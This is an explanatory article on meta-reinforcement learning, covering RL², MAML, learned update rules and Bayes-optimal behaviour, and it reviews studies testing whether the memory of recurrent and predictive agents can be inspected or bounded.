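# Meta-learned learning rules in reinforcement learning agents: how they work, and whether they can be inspected or constrained

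## What it means to learn a learning rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Usually people write the procedure that turns this experience into better behavior. In meta-reinforcement learning, a second, slower training process runs over many tasks and produces all or part of that procedure.

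*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a trade-off. A learned procedure can need far less experience on a new task than a hand-written one, but producing it takes more data than ordinary training, and it may fit the training tasks so closely that it works poorly on others. The survey uses the example of a robot chef that must work in kitchens with different layouts, where pots and spices are out of sight. A robot that learned each kitchen from scratch would be slow and, while its early behavior was still random, possibly dangerous. Training across many practice kitchens could teach it how to learn a new one, including where to look first and what to remember. This example is aspirational, as the survey acknowledges, and actual robotics work has stayed with narrower problems such as manipulation and walking.

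### The ingredients of reinforcement learning

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the number of steps in one episode. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For example, *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses a five-by-five grid as a test. The state is the cell that the agent occupies, the actions are moves, and one cell is the goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to find out where the goal is.

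A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 10 adds about 0.35 to the return, so a short route to the goal is worth more than a long one. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The survey defines an algorithm for doing this as a function *f* that takes in all the data gathered so far and outputs the parameters of a policy. This definition makes learning a learning rule possible, because researchers can give *f* adjustable parameters and train it like any other function.

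Three standard ingredients of hand-written algorithms come up often. A value function V(s) predicts the return the agent will collect from state s onward. Temporal-difference learning improves that prediction by moving V(s) toward the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state. Using a later prediction as the target for an earlier one is called bootstrapping. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO improves the policy in moderate steps because its training objective gives no further credit once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent, in the direction that seemed to increase the return.

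### Two loops and one objective

The inner loop is the learning within one task. It is produced by the outer loop, which is training across many tasks. In the grid, the outer loop places the goal in some cell and lets the agent play several episodes while the goal stays put. It then adjusts the learning rule based on the rewards the agent received, moves the goal and starts again. An agent's whole time on one task is called a trial, or lifetime.

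Let θ stand for the meta-parameters, the numbers that the outer loop adjusts, and $f_\theta$ for the learning rule that they define. Let p(M) be the distribution from which the outer loop draws tasks, H the number of episodes in a trial, and G(τ) the return of episode τ. The outer loop then looks for the θ that maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_h) \;\middle|\; f_\theta, M\right]\right]$$

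To compute this objective, we draw a task, let the rule learn on it for H episodes, add up the returns from episode K onward, and average over tasks. Unlike the ordinary objective, the sum includes episodes in which the agent is still learning. With K = 0, every episode counts, including the first, when the agent knows nothing about the task. To score well on the grid, the agent must then search the unvisited cells without retracing its steps and, once it has found the goal, walk straight there in every later episode. With a larger K, the first episodes don't count, which Beck and colleagues note allows more risk-taking. K therefore determines how heavily the outer loop penalizes mistakes during learning, and so affects how boldly the agent explores under the finished rule.

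Transfer learning and multi-task reinforcement learning each lack some part of this. In transfer learning, developers train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another. In *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020) acknowledge that the boundary between transfer learning and meta-learning has blurred. They distinguish the two by their objectives, since a meta-learner explicitly optimizes performance across a distribution of tasks and pretraining need not. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent knows which task it faces. On the grid, it would receive the goal's coordinates and would not need to search for the goal.

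How much of the learning rule the outer loop learns varies widely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the outer loop as a search over hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the initial weights. In *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), the meta-parameters are part of the loss function that trains the agent, as discount factors or as weights on its separate terms. In the most extreme case, a neural network replaces the whole formula. All of these are called "meta-learned", but they are very different to examine, because a learned discount factor is one number with a known meaning, while the weights of a network that replaces an entire algorithm can't be interpreted that way.

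The method also doesn't determine which component belongs in which loop. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical agents (agents that choose among lower-level skills), compares two designs. In one, the skills adapt within each task, while the outer loop learns when a skill should end and what reward it should pursue, so some of the agent's own reward functions are products of training. In the other, the outer loop produces the skills, and only the choice among them adapts within each task. In every version of the method, people choose the training tasks and the form that the learned function may take instead of writing the algorithm. These choices also give a developer the most direct influence over the result.

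### Where the learned rule sits

A learned rule can take the form of updates to the agent's memory. A recurrent neural network has a hidden state, a set of internal activations that carries over from each step to the next. At every step, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one, the environment's current state, the agent's last action and the reward that followed. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights until these updates function as a learning algorithm, and then the weights are frozen. The agent stores what it learns about a new task in the hidden state, so resetting that state erases it. *RL²* (2016) is named after this arrangement, in which slow reinforcement learning of the weights produces fast reinforcement learning in the hidden state.

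Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) stress in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* that the procedure in the hidden state can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights, both in how fast it learns and in how it explores. A developer may therefore know the training algorithm line by line and still not know how the finished agent learns.

A learned rule can also be a function that changes another network's weights. The function takes an agent's experience as input and outputs a weight change, or a target or loss that determines the weight change. The agent's weights change throughout its lifetime, while the function, usually a neural network itself (the meta-network), stays the same. The survey lists two such methods, LPG and MetaGenRL, under long lifetimes, meaning hundreds of episodes or more. DiscoRL, which appeared in 2025, also works this way.

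Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) lies between the two. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. The outer loop learns only the starting weights, and the update is ordinary gradient descent on a loss, which for reinforcement learning amounts to gradient ascent on return. Write φ₀ for the starting weights, α for the step size and Ĵ for the return estimated from data D₀ that the starting policy collected. One inner step on a task is

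$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(D_0, \pi_{\phi_0})$$

The agent then collects fresh data with the updated policy. The outer loop estimates how the return on this second batch would change if the starting weights were slightly different, and moves φ₀ in the direction that increases that return on average across tasks. This requires differentiating through the inner loop's gradient update. In terms of the objective above, the simplest version sets K = 1 and H = 2, so the agent uses the first episode to gather data and only the second episode's return counts toward the objective.

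Finn and colleagues tested the method on a point that had to reach goals in a unit square, and on two simulated robots, a flat "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that had to run at a new speed or in a new direction. A single gradient step produced most of the needed change, and further steps helped. Networks pretrained on the same tasks in the ordinary way adapted much more slowly and sometimes did worse than networks with random starting weights. In a simpler experiment, the team trained a network on many sine waves of different height and phase, then gave it a few points from a new wave, all from one half of the range. After fine-tuning, the network also got the other half roughly right. The gradient formula contains nothing about sine waves, so the knowledge that the curve repeats must lie in the starting weights. Someone who reads only the update rule, which is public and simple, therefore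 misses most of what the outer loop learned.

The memory-based design and MAML also differ in how they are likely to fail. According to the survey, MAML's gradient descent can, under certain conditions, learn any task from its starting point, including tasks outside the training distribution, but it can update only after complete episodes. A recurrent agent can change its behavior after a single reward, but its training optimizes that behavior for the training distribution, and it may generalize badly to tasks outside it.

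| Design | What changes during learning | What is fixed | What an inspector could look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based learner | The hidden state, or the contents of the context | All weights | Internal activity at each step; the actions that follow when someone edits the history of rewards |
| MAML | The agent's weights, by gradient steps | The learned starting weights, the update formula | The formula itself; the starting weights; the weights before and after each step |
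| Learned update rule | The agent's weights, by the rule's output | The meta-network | The update that the meta-network produces for a chosen piece of experience; the agent's weights over its lifetime |

The systems are less clear-cut than the table's rows. In the recurrent hypernetwork that Beck, Xiong and colleagues tested on the grid, a recurrent network outputs all the weights of a second network, which then picks the action. The policy's weights change as experience comes in, without any gradient step, and only the recurrent memory persists from one moment to the next. Whether "the weights" change is therefore a poor basis for classifying an agent. It is safer to ask which quantities carry information forward in time, since an inspector would have to record those.

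### From 1987 to 2025

The idea is older than deep learning. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a system that can learn how to learn should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. Computers at the time were too weak for much more than an illustration. Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worked on learning the rule by which a network's connections change, and in 1993 Schmidhuber described recurrent networks that could in principle run and improve their own weight-change algorithm. Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues made the memory-based version work for supervised learning in 2001. At each step, their network received the correct answer to the previous step. After training, it kept improving at new tasks with its weights held constant.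 Two groups adapted this to reinforcement learning in 2016 by replacing the correct answer with reward, and MAML followed in 2017. Most of the literature the survey covers dates from after 2016. By 2025, researchers were discovering update rules at scale, with DiscoRL as the leading case.

### What "inspect" and "constrain" mean

Inspecting a learned rule means describing what it computes well enough to predict what it will do in new cases. Access to the weights is not enough, nor is a plausible account of past behavior. Suppose a trained agent on the grid finds the goal in its first episode and walks straight to it in the second. One observer says the agent returns to wherever it last received a reward. Another says it returns to the goal of the first episode and ignores everything afterward. If the goal never moved during a training trial, both descriptions fit all the training data. To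 tell them apart, someone could move the goal after the second episode to a cell on the agent's usual route. Both observers expect the agent to take that route in the third episode and find the reward at the new cell. In the fourth, the first observer expects it to stop at the new cell, while the second expects it to walk on to the old one.

Constraining a learned rule means guaranteeing that some behavior cannot occur or that some quantity stays within a bound. Clipping in PPO is weaker than a constraint, though easy to mistake for one. It removes the incentive for large policy changes, but the probabilities can still move past the threshold. Clipping still has a large practical benefit. In tests by Schulman and colleagues on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping at 20 percent and −0.39 with no limit.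 An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), does impose a hard limit on the difference between the old and new policies. But that limit applies to an average over the states the agent visited, and the algorithm enforces it through an approximation, so the policy could change sharply in one rare state.

The scope of a bound matters as much as its strictness. Both methods apply to the size of a single update, so large changes can still accumulate. If an action's probability rises by 20 percent twenty times in a row, it goes from 1 percent to about 38 percent without any step exceeding the threshold. A wall in the grid is a cruder but stronger constraint. As long as the environment blocks the move, the agent cannot enter the cell behind the wall, whatever its learning rule computes. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the rule. Conversely, an observer might predict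 perfectly that an agent will explore a dangerous cell first but be unable to prevent it.

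## Recurrent agents that learn through memory

RL² is the standard example of a memory-based learner, and the name now refers to both versions that appeared in 2016. The agents are small, and some of their tasks are simple enough that one can calculate the best possible behavior. Researchers can therefore compare the learned rule with a known ideal, both in what the agent does and in what it stores.

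### How RL² works

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, supplied the state, last action and reward together with a flag that marks the end of an episode, which is all that a hand-written algorithm would receive. A final layer of the network turns the hidden state into a probability for each action. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from the training distribution and set the hidden state to a fixed starting value.
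2. Let the network act for several episodes. The environment returns to its start after each episode, but the hidden state carries over.
3. Adjust the weights to increase the total reward of the whole trial. Duan and colleagues used TRPO for this step. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains a value function alongside the policy.
4. Clear the hidden state and draw another task.

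After training, the procedure is the same except that step 3 is dropped. The agent can use what it learned in one episode in the next only because the hidden state carries over, and the state is cleared between tasks so that evidence about the last task doesn't mislead the agent in the next one. The agent also needs the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed it and kept all other inputs, performance fell to chance on every bandit task they tried.

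One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows how far the learned procedure can differ from the algorithm that trained it. They trained a network with a model-free method, which makes rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the environment, and tested it on a two-stage task from neuroscience. One action leads to state A 75 percent of the time and otherwise to state B, and the other action has the reverse odds. One state gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and the state with the higher odds varies from trial to trial. If the agent picks the action that usually leads to B but lands in A and gets a reward, a learner that just repeats rewarded actions would choose the same action again. A learner that takes the odds into account would switch to the action that usually leads to A. The trained network's choices fit the switching pattern. Wang and colleagues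 caution that this pattern has other possible explanations, which is a recurring difficulty with tests based on behavior alone.

### One trial on a two-armed bandit

A bandit is a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", like the levers of slot machines, and each arm gives a reward with its own probability. In one version that Wang and colleagues used, two arms reward the agent with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is either 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance. The agent never sees p and has 100 pulls to collect as much reward as it can.

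The table shows an ideal learner's first five pulls. The network receives the reward from each pull as an input at the next pull.

| Pull | Last action and reward in the input | Arm pulled | Reward | Probability that arm 1 is better, after this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | arm 1, reward 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | arm 1, reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | arm 1, reward 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
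| 5 | arm 1, reward 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

The numbers in the last column come from Bayes' rule. A payoff on arm 1 is three times as likely if arm 1 is the better arm (0.75 against 0.25), so it triples the odds that arm 1 is better. A failure on arm 1 divides those odds by three. At the fifth pull, a failure on arm 2 raises the probability that arm 1 is better, because one arm must be good if the other is bad.

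This probability is the agent's belief state. To calculate it, the agent only needs one whole number *d*, the number of pieces of evidence for arm 1 minus the number for arm 2. The belief is then $3^d/(1+3^d)$. This makes *d* a sufficient statistic, a summary of past experience that keeps everything the agent needs to act or predict optimally. If RL² has learned this task perfectly, its hidden state must contain *d* in some form, though it may contain a lot more.

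In their usual form, common hand-written bandit algorithms don't use the link between the arms, so they learn nothing about arm 1 from pulling arm 2. UCB, for example, keeps a separate optimistic estimate for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest one. Thompson sampling draws a random payoff for each arm from a distribution based on the evidence so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on linked arms did use the link, but they did worse when the arms were independent.

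Both arms are equally informative in this task, so the agent loses nothing by always pulling the arm that looks better. Wang and colleagues built another task to test whether a network would give up immediate reward for information. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the good arm (0.2 means arm 2). The agent has five pulls. If it starts with the informative arm, it collects 20.55 on average, 0.55 from the first pull and 5 from each of the other four. If it tries the ordinary arms one by one until it finds the good one, it collects 11 on average. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then kept pulling the good arm.

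### Why the training objective favors Bayes-optimal behavior

A Bayes-optimal agent is one with the highest expected return when tasks come from a known distribution. The outer loop maximizes the average return over tasks from the training distribution, so its best possible result is, almost by definition, a Bayes-optimal agent for that distribution. It's less obvious why the network should learn to do something equivalent to Bayesian updating when nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains this for prediction first, where the mathematics is simpler.

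Suppose a network has to predict the tosses of a biased coin, and each training sequence uses a new coin. Let M be the coin, p(M) the distribution that it comes from, τ a sequence of tosses, and ℓ(π; τ) the loss of predictor π on that sequence. Training minimizes

$$\sum_M p(M) \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid M)\, \ell(\pi;\tau) \;=\; \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, \ell(\pi;\tau), \qquad P(\tau) = \sum_M p(M)\,P(\tau\mid M)$$

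The two sides are equal because the loss depends on the tosses but not on which coin produced them. The network therefore trains on a mixture of all the coins. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened, it is lowest when the network's probabilities match those of the mixture. The best prediction for the next toss is then

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$$

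This is the Bayesian prediction. It averages over all possible coins and weights each one by how probable the earlier tosses have made it.

As an example, let q be a coin's chance of heads, and suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1,1). After two heads and one tail, the probability that the next toss comes up heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q \cdot q^2(1-q)\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^2(1-q)\,dq} = \frac{1/20}{1/12} = \frac{3}{5}$$

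The network can learn the correct prediction from the training data without calculating these integrals. Among training sequences that begin with two heads and a tail, 60 percent continue with heads, so a network that predicts any other probability has a higher average loss. Grouping the training sequences by what the network has seen so far gives the same prediction as Bayes' rule. The same calculation applies to a bandit arm with two successes and one failure, whose expected payoff is 3/5, not the raw average of 2/3.

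In general, after h heads and k tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(h + k + 2). This formula doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, so the two counts are a sufficient statistic. There are more than a million possible sequences of 20 tosses but only 21 pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted the two main directions in which its memory varied. The plot resembled the grid of counts that theory predicts, in which sequences with the same counts lead to the same point.

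An agent that makes decisions also has to weigh the value of exploring. Suppose it knows that one arm gives a reward 60 percent of the time and has never tried the other, whose chance of reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The unknown arm looks worse because its expected chance of reward is 50 percent. With three pulls left, the agent should start with the known arm, for an expected total of 1.80 rewards against 1.78. With four left, it should start with the unknown arm, for 2.43 against 2.40, because it has enough time to benefit if that arm turns out to be good. To maximize its average return over many trials, an agent has to choose correctly in both cases. The objective includes no bonus for exploration, so *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the trade-off as implicit.

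The training signal affects how an agent explores. Ortega and colleagues also describe agents trained to imitate an expert who knows the task and always acts optimally for it. These agents learn Thompson sampling, which means they choose each action with the probability that it's the expert's action. Such an agent would never pull the informative arm in the eleven-armed task, because an expert who already knows the good arm has no reason to. Developers who train a learner on expert demonstrations instead of reward can therefore get a learner that doesn't seek information when doing so means giving up immediate reward.

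The Bayesian argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal predictor and that training fully converges. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states both conditions explicitly. The argument doesn't depend on recurrence, so it also covers transformers. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) consider the requirement on the network unproblematic because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem that guarantees training will find the optimum.

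The early experiments show that the convergence condition can fail. Duan and colleagues compared their agent, RL², with the Gittins index, which gives each arm a score. Choosing the arm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal when the arms are independent, rewards are discounted and the number of pulls is unlimited. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² earned an average total reward of 6.7 and the Gittins index 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9, the Gittins index 463.7 and random choice 249.6. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better rule than the one that reinforcement learning found in the outer loop.

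Results on small random Markov decision processes were similar. RL² beat every hand-written algorithm it was compared with when it had 10 episodes per task (156.2 against 150.2 for the runner-up), but fell behind the best of them at 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Whether training succeeded also depended on luck. Wang and colleagues trained agents to choose between two unfamiliar images, one of which always gave a reward. The successful agents chose correctly from the second attempt on, but only 43 percent of training runs reached that level, even with the best settings and the better of two architectures.

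### Comparing the network with an optimal agent

Good scores show that an agent behaves well on average, but not that it tracks beliefs internally. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested both behavior and memory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten tasks, the network had to predict the next observation from a biased coin, a three-sided die, an exponential distribution or a normal distribution, each with different priors. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps, and the team trained ten networks on each.

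The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents, making nearly the same predictions and earning nearly the same reward on the bandits. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same optimal behavior. Networks that had no memory and saw only the last few observations performed much worse when that window was short, as one would expect if the task requires a summary of the whole history.

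To compare the insides, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a concept from theoretical computer science. With its weights frozen, a recurrent network is a state machine: an input and a current state determine an output and a next state. The optimal agent is a state machine too, with counts or similar summaries as its states. Machine M *simulates* machine N if some function φ from the states of N to the states of M meets two conditions:

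- When an input moves N from state s to state s′, the same input moves M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- For every state s and every input, N in state s gives the same output as M in state φ(s).

If each machine simulates the other, Mikulik and colleagues call them computationally equivalent.

This is a stricter standard than equal behavior. Suppose two predictors for the coin always make the same predictions, but one stores only the counts of heads and tails, while the other stores the full sequence of tosses and computes the counts each time it predicts. The counting predictor simulates the sequence predictor, since every sequence has exactly one pair of counts. The reverse fails because heads-tails and tails-heads are separate states in the sequence predictor but the same state in the counting predictor, and no function can map that shared state to both.

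Real networks have continuous states, so the team used an approximate version. They ran both agents on the same inputs and trained a small neural network to serve as φ in each direction. *State dissimilarity* measures how far the mapped states are from the states the other agent reached. *Output dissimilarity* measures how much the output changes when the mapped state replaces the original. Before this comparison, they reduced the network's memory (64 dimensions for prediction and 512 for bandits) to the few directions in which it varied most.

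Mapping the trained network's states to the optimal agent's states gave low values for both dissimilarities on almost every task. In the opposite direction, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store unnecessary information, such as the order of the tosses, so that one state of the optimal agent corresponds to several states of the network. Nothing in training penalizes this. Their procedure could also have contributed, because when they inserted a state from the optimal agent into the network, they could set only the few main directions of its memory and filled in average values for the rest. This may have removed details that the output depends on.

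Untrained networks often scored about as well on state dissimilarity as trained ones, notably on the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send every history to its own point in memory, and a flexible enough φ can then recover the counts from that point, even though the network doesn't use them. The few main directions also captured most of the variation in memory before training (93 to 98 percent) and slightly less afterward (88 to 97 percent), so a compact memory isn't a sign of learning here either.

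This limits what the favorable direction can prove. If φ recovers the optimal agent's state accurately, the output computed from that state is the optimal output, so comparing it with the network's own output repeats the comparison of behavior. The low scores in this direction therefore show that the network behaves optimally and that its memory contains enough to reconstruct the counts, though the memory often contained enough before training. The opposite direction is a more demanding test, in which the experimenters construct a memory state from the counts, insert it into the network and check the output. The results in this direction were weaker. The title's claim that the agents "implement" Bayes-optimal agents is therefore well supported for their behavior but only partly supported for their internal computation.

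Mikulik and colleagues hope tests like this could sort agents into equivalence classes, so that a finding about one agent would safely apply to all others in its class. Each agent in a class would then have to be able to simulate the others. Otherwise, an agent whose memory also records the order of events could be grouped with agents that don't record it, and could act on that extra information in unfamiliar situations.

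### What equal behavior leaves open

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, looked for belief states without examining the memory itself. They described the whole set of tasks as one partially observable environment, in which the agent can't see which task it is currently facing. An optimal agent in such an environment keeps a belief about what it can't see, so they proposed that the hidden state of RL² serves as this belief.

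Alver and Precup's main experiment used a bandit with two possible tasks. In one, arm 1 always paid 1 and arm 2 never paid, and in the other the payoffs were reversed. Each trial had ten pulls. RL² averaged a total reward of 9.5 per trial, the best possible average, since the first pull is a guess worth 0.5 on average and the other nine can each pay 1. They compared it with RL¹, an agent whose memory they cleared between pulls. From the second pull on, they gave RL¹ the identity of the task. RL¹ learned at a similar rate, ended with the same reward and behaved the same way. Because RL¹ had received information about the task in place of memory, Alver and Precup concluded that RL² must be carrying a belief about the task from pull to pull.

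This inference doesn't hold up, because the comparison shows only that knowing the task is enough to produce the behavior, which can also arise in other ways. For example, the rule "repeat the last action if it was rewarded, and otherwise switch" also averages 9.5. It requires no memory, because the last action and the last reward are already among the network's inputs. An RL² agent could therefore ignore its hidden state completely and still match RL¹ on every pull.

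Alver and Precup also used a corridor with the goal at either the left or the right end. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second. A simple rule without memory would again be enough to produce this behavior: keep moving in the direction of the last action, and turn around at an end without a reward. If the last action stays in the input when the second episode begins, this rule takes the agent directly to the goal.

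Beliefs are also hard to detect in tasks without randomness. In this bandit, one pull reveals which task it is, so an agent that stores a probability looks the same as one that stores a label. The bandit with payoffs of 0.25 and 0.75 would distinguish them. After the third pull in the table above, arm 1 has just failed but still has a 75 percent chance of being better, so an agent that tracks beliefs pulls it again, unlike an agent that switches after every failure.

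An even more informative test would be to take the hidden state from a trial in which arm 1 was ahead and insert it into a trial in which arm 2 was ahead, keeping the inputs the same. If the agent then chose arm 1, that would show that its memory records which arm is ahead and influences the choice. Alver and Precup may still be right about RL². Their account fits the theory, and Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, in which evidence builds up gradually, support it better than Alver and Precup's own experiments do.

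### Describing an agent with a smaller model

Another way to study a learned rule is to fit a simpler model to the agent's choices and examine its parameters. Wang and colleagues did this for an agent playing a bandit whose payoffs changed within each trial, slowly in some and quickly in others. They used the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a formula from psychology that moves an action's estimated value toward each new reward by a fixed fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. A good learner should use a higher rate when payoffs change quickly, because old evidence goes out of date sooner.

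The fits indicated that the network did this. Models with a separate learning rate for each block of trials fit its choices better than models with a single rate, and the estimated rates were higher where payoffs changed quickly. As a control, the team ran the same analysis on choices from a Rescorla-Wagner learner and found no benefit from separate rates. Allowing for occasional lapses also improved the fit to the network's choices, which the team took as a sign that the network wasn't following the fitted rule exactly.

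With this approach, the researcher has to guess the right formula beforehand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the formula with a recurrent network of one to four units, which they trained to predict the choices of a single subject. With so few units, a researcher can plot how the network's whole state changes after each action and reward. Most of their work concerns animals and people, but they also applied the method to agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning. For such agents, the method is a form of distillation that produces a compact description of the agent's choices and testable predictions about new situations. But the tiny network is fitted to behavior, so it has the same limitation as the comparison with RL¹. Even if a two-unit model predicts an agent's choices perfectly, the agent's own memory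 may be organized differently or hold other information.

### Training the memory to predict

Developers can also train agents so that their memory is easier to read. In ordinary RL², reward is the only training signal, so it shapes both what the network remembers and how it acts. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) trains the two separately. In its agent, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds into a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers that describe a probability distribution over a hidden variable m. Two further networks use m and the chosen action to predict the next observation and the next reward. The policy receives only the bottleneck, and reward trains only the policy.

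At each step, training of the memory maximizes

$$\log p(o_{t+1}\mid m_t,a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1}\mid m_t,a_t) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,q(m_t\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m_{t-1}\mid\tau_{:t-1})\right]$$

Here *o* is the observation, *r* the reward, *a* the action and q(m | τ) the distribution that the bottleneck encodes after history τ. The first two terms are larger when the predictions are more accurate. The last term subtracts a small penalty, weighted by β = 0.01, for how much the distribution has changed since the previous step. The memory should therefore change only when new evidence improves its predictions, roughly as a belief does.

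Kuo and colleagues compared this agent with an RL² agent that had the same layers, including the bottleneck, but no prediction networks. They used the simulation test, and their tasks went beyond simple bandits to include the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 80 percent of the time in the easier version and 70 percent in the harder one. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is at least 91 percent sure where the treasure is. At 80 percent accuracy, it reaches that level after hearing the tiger twice on the same side (94 percent), and at 70 percent accuracy it needs three times (93 percent). In a further version, the tiger changes sides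 with a 10 percent chance at every step, so a belief of 94 percent falls to 85 percent if the agent waits one step without new information.

On the easier tasks, both agents came close to the optimal return, but the predictive agent's bottleneck was closer to the optimal belief state than the ordinary agent's. This was especially true when mapping from the optimal agent to the network, the direction that had caused problems in 2020. The ordinary agent's bottleneck was the same size, so compression alone can't explain the difference. On the hardest Tiger task, with a moving tiger and 70 percent accuracy, only the predictive agent approached the optimal return.

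The same happened on a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit. The ordinary agent learned to pull the informative arm first but then didn't use the information consistently. RL² had solved this task in the original experiment, where the network received the reward through a separate input for each possible value. Kuo and colleagues supplied it as a plain number. How developers encode the reward can therefore affect whether an agent of this type learns to use information that it gave up reward to get.

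Removing the penalty on changing the distribution worsened the match with the optimal beliefs on most tasks, by far the most on the eleven-armed bandit. Training the memory on reward as well brought no further improvement. The predictive agent also coped better with some changes made to the task after training. The additional networks increased training time by 30 to 40 percent.

This design makes the agent easier to inspect because the policy receives only the bottleneck, so any influence of past experience on the current action must pass through a handful of numbers that an inspector can record. The architecture guarantees this, whatever the agent learns in training. However, the recurrent layer behind the bottleneck remained far from the minimal belief state in the predictive agent too. It stores extra information about the past, some of which could reach the bottleneck later. Kuo and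 colleagues also found the reservoir effect again, because a flexible map could already recover the optimal beliefs from the recurrent layer in untrained networks. A probe's success on an agent's memory is therefore hard to interpret without running the same probe on an untrained copy.

### The need for a known answer

All the comparisons with an optimal agent require working out the optimal agent first. This is possible for coins, small bandits and the Tiger problem. Kuo and colleagues also wanted a task with continuous movement, so they designed one in which a cart on a track has to find out from noisy rewards whether its goal is on the left or the right. They describe it as a simplified version of a standard test in which a simulated robot must run in an initially unknown direction. They had to simplify the test because the optimal beliefs and policy for continuous tasks are usually too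 hard to compute. So even a simulated robot can be too complex for this kind of check, although RL² is routinely trained on them.

Mikulik and colleagues point out that the simulation test can compare any two agents, even if neither is optimal. If two large agents simulated each other, a finding about one would apply to the other, but the match wouldn't explain how either works. Comparing an agent with a known solution gives the agent's states a meaning, such as "two successes and one failure on arm 1". When no solution is known, researchers have to propose their own account of what the memory represents and test it by intervening.

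The test is also limited to the histories that the experimenters feed to both agents. Mikulik and colleagues think the main difficulty in scaling it up is finding histories that cover enough of the possible experiences. For the bandits, they generated the histories by letting the trained network play. An agent seldom pulls an arm it has learned to avoid, so it does this repeatedly in few of the histories, and a close match is little evidence of how it would learn from repeated pulls of that arm.

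## Learning algorithms inside transformers

A recurrent network compresses its experience into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps the experience itself in its input, called the context. The context is a sequence of tokens, and for a reinforcement learning agent one token can hold one step of experience: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. In each layer of the network, an operation called attention gathers information for a token from other tokens, giving more weight to closer matches, and adds the result to the token's vector of numbers. If the agent's actions improve as the record of experience grows while the weights stay frozen, the transformer is a memory-based learner, and researchers call the improvement in-context reinforcement learning.

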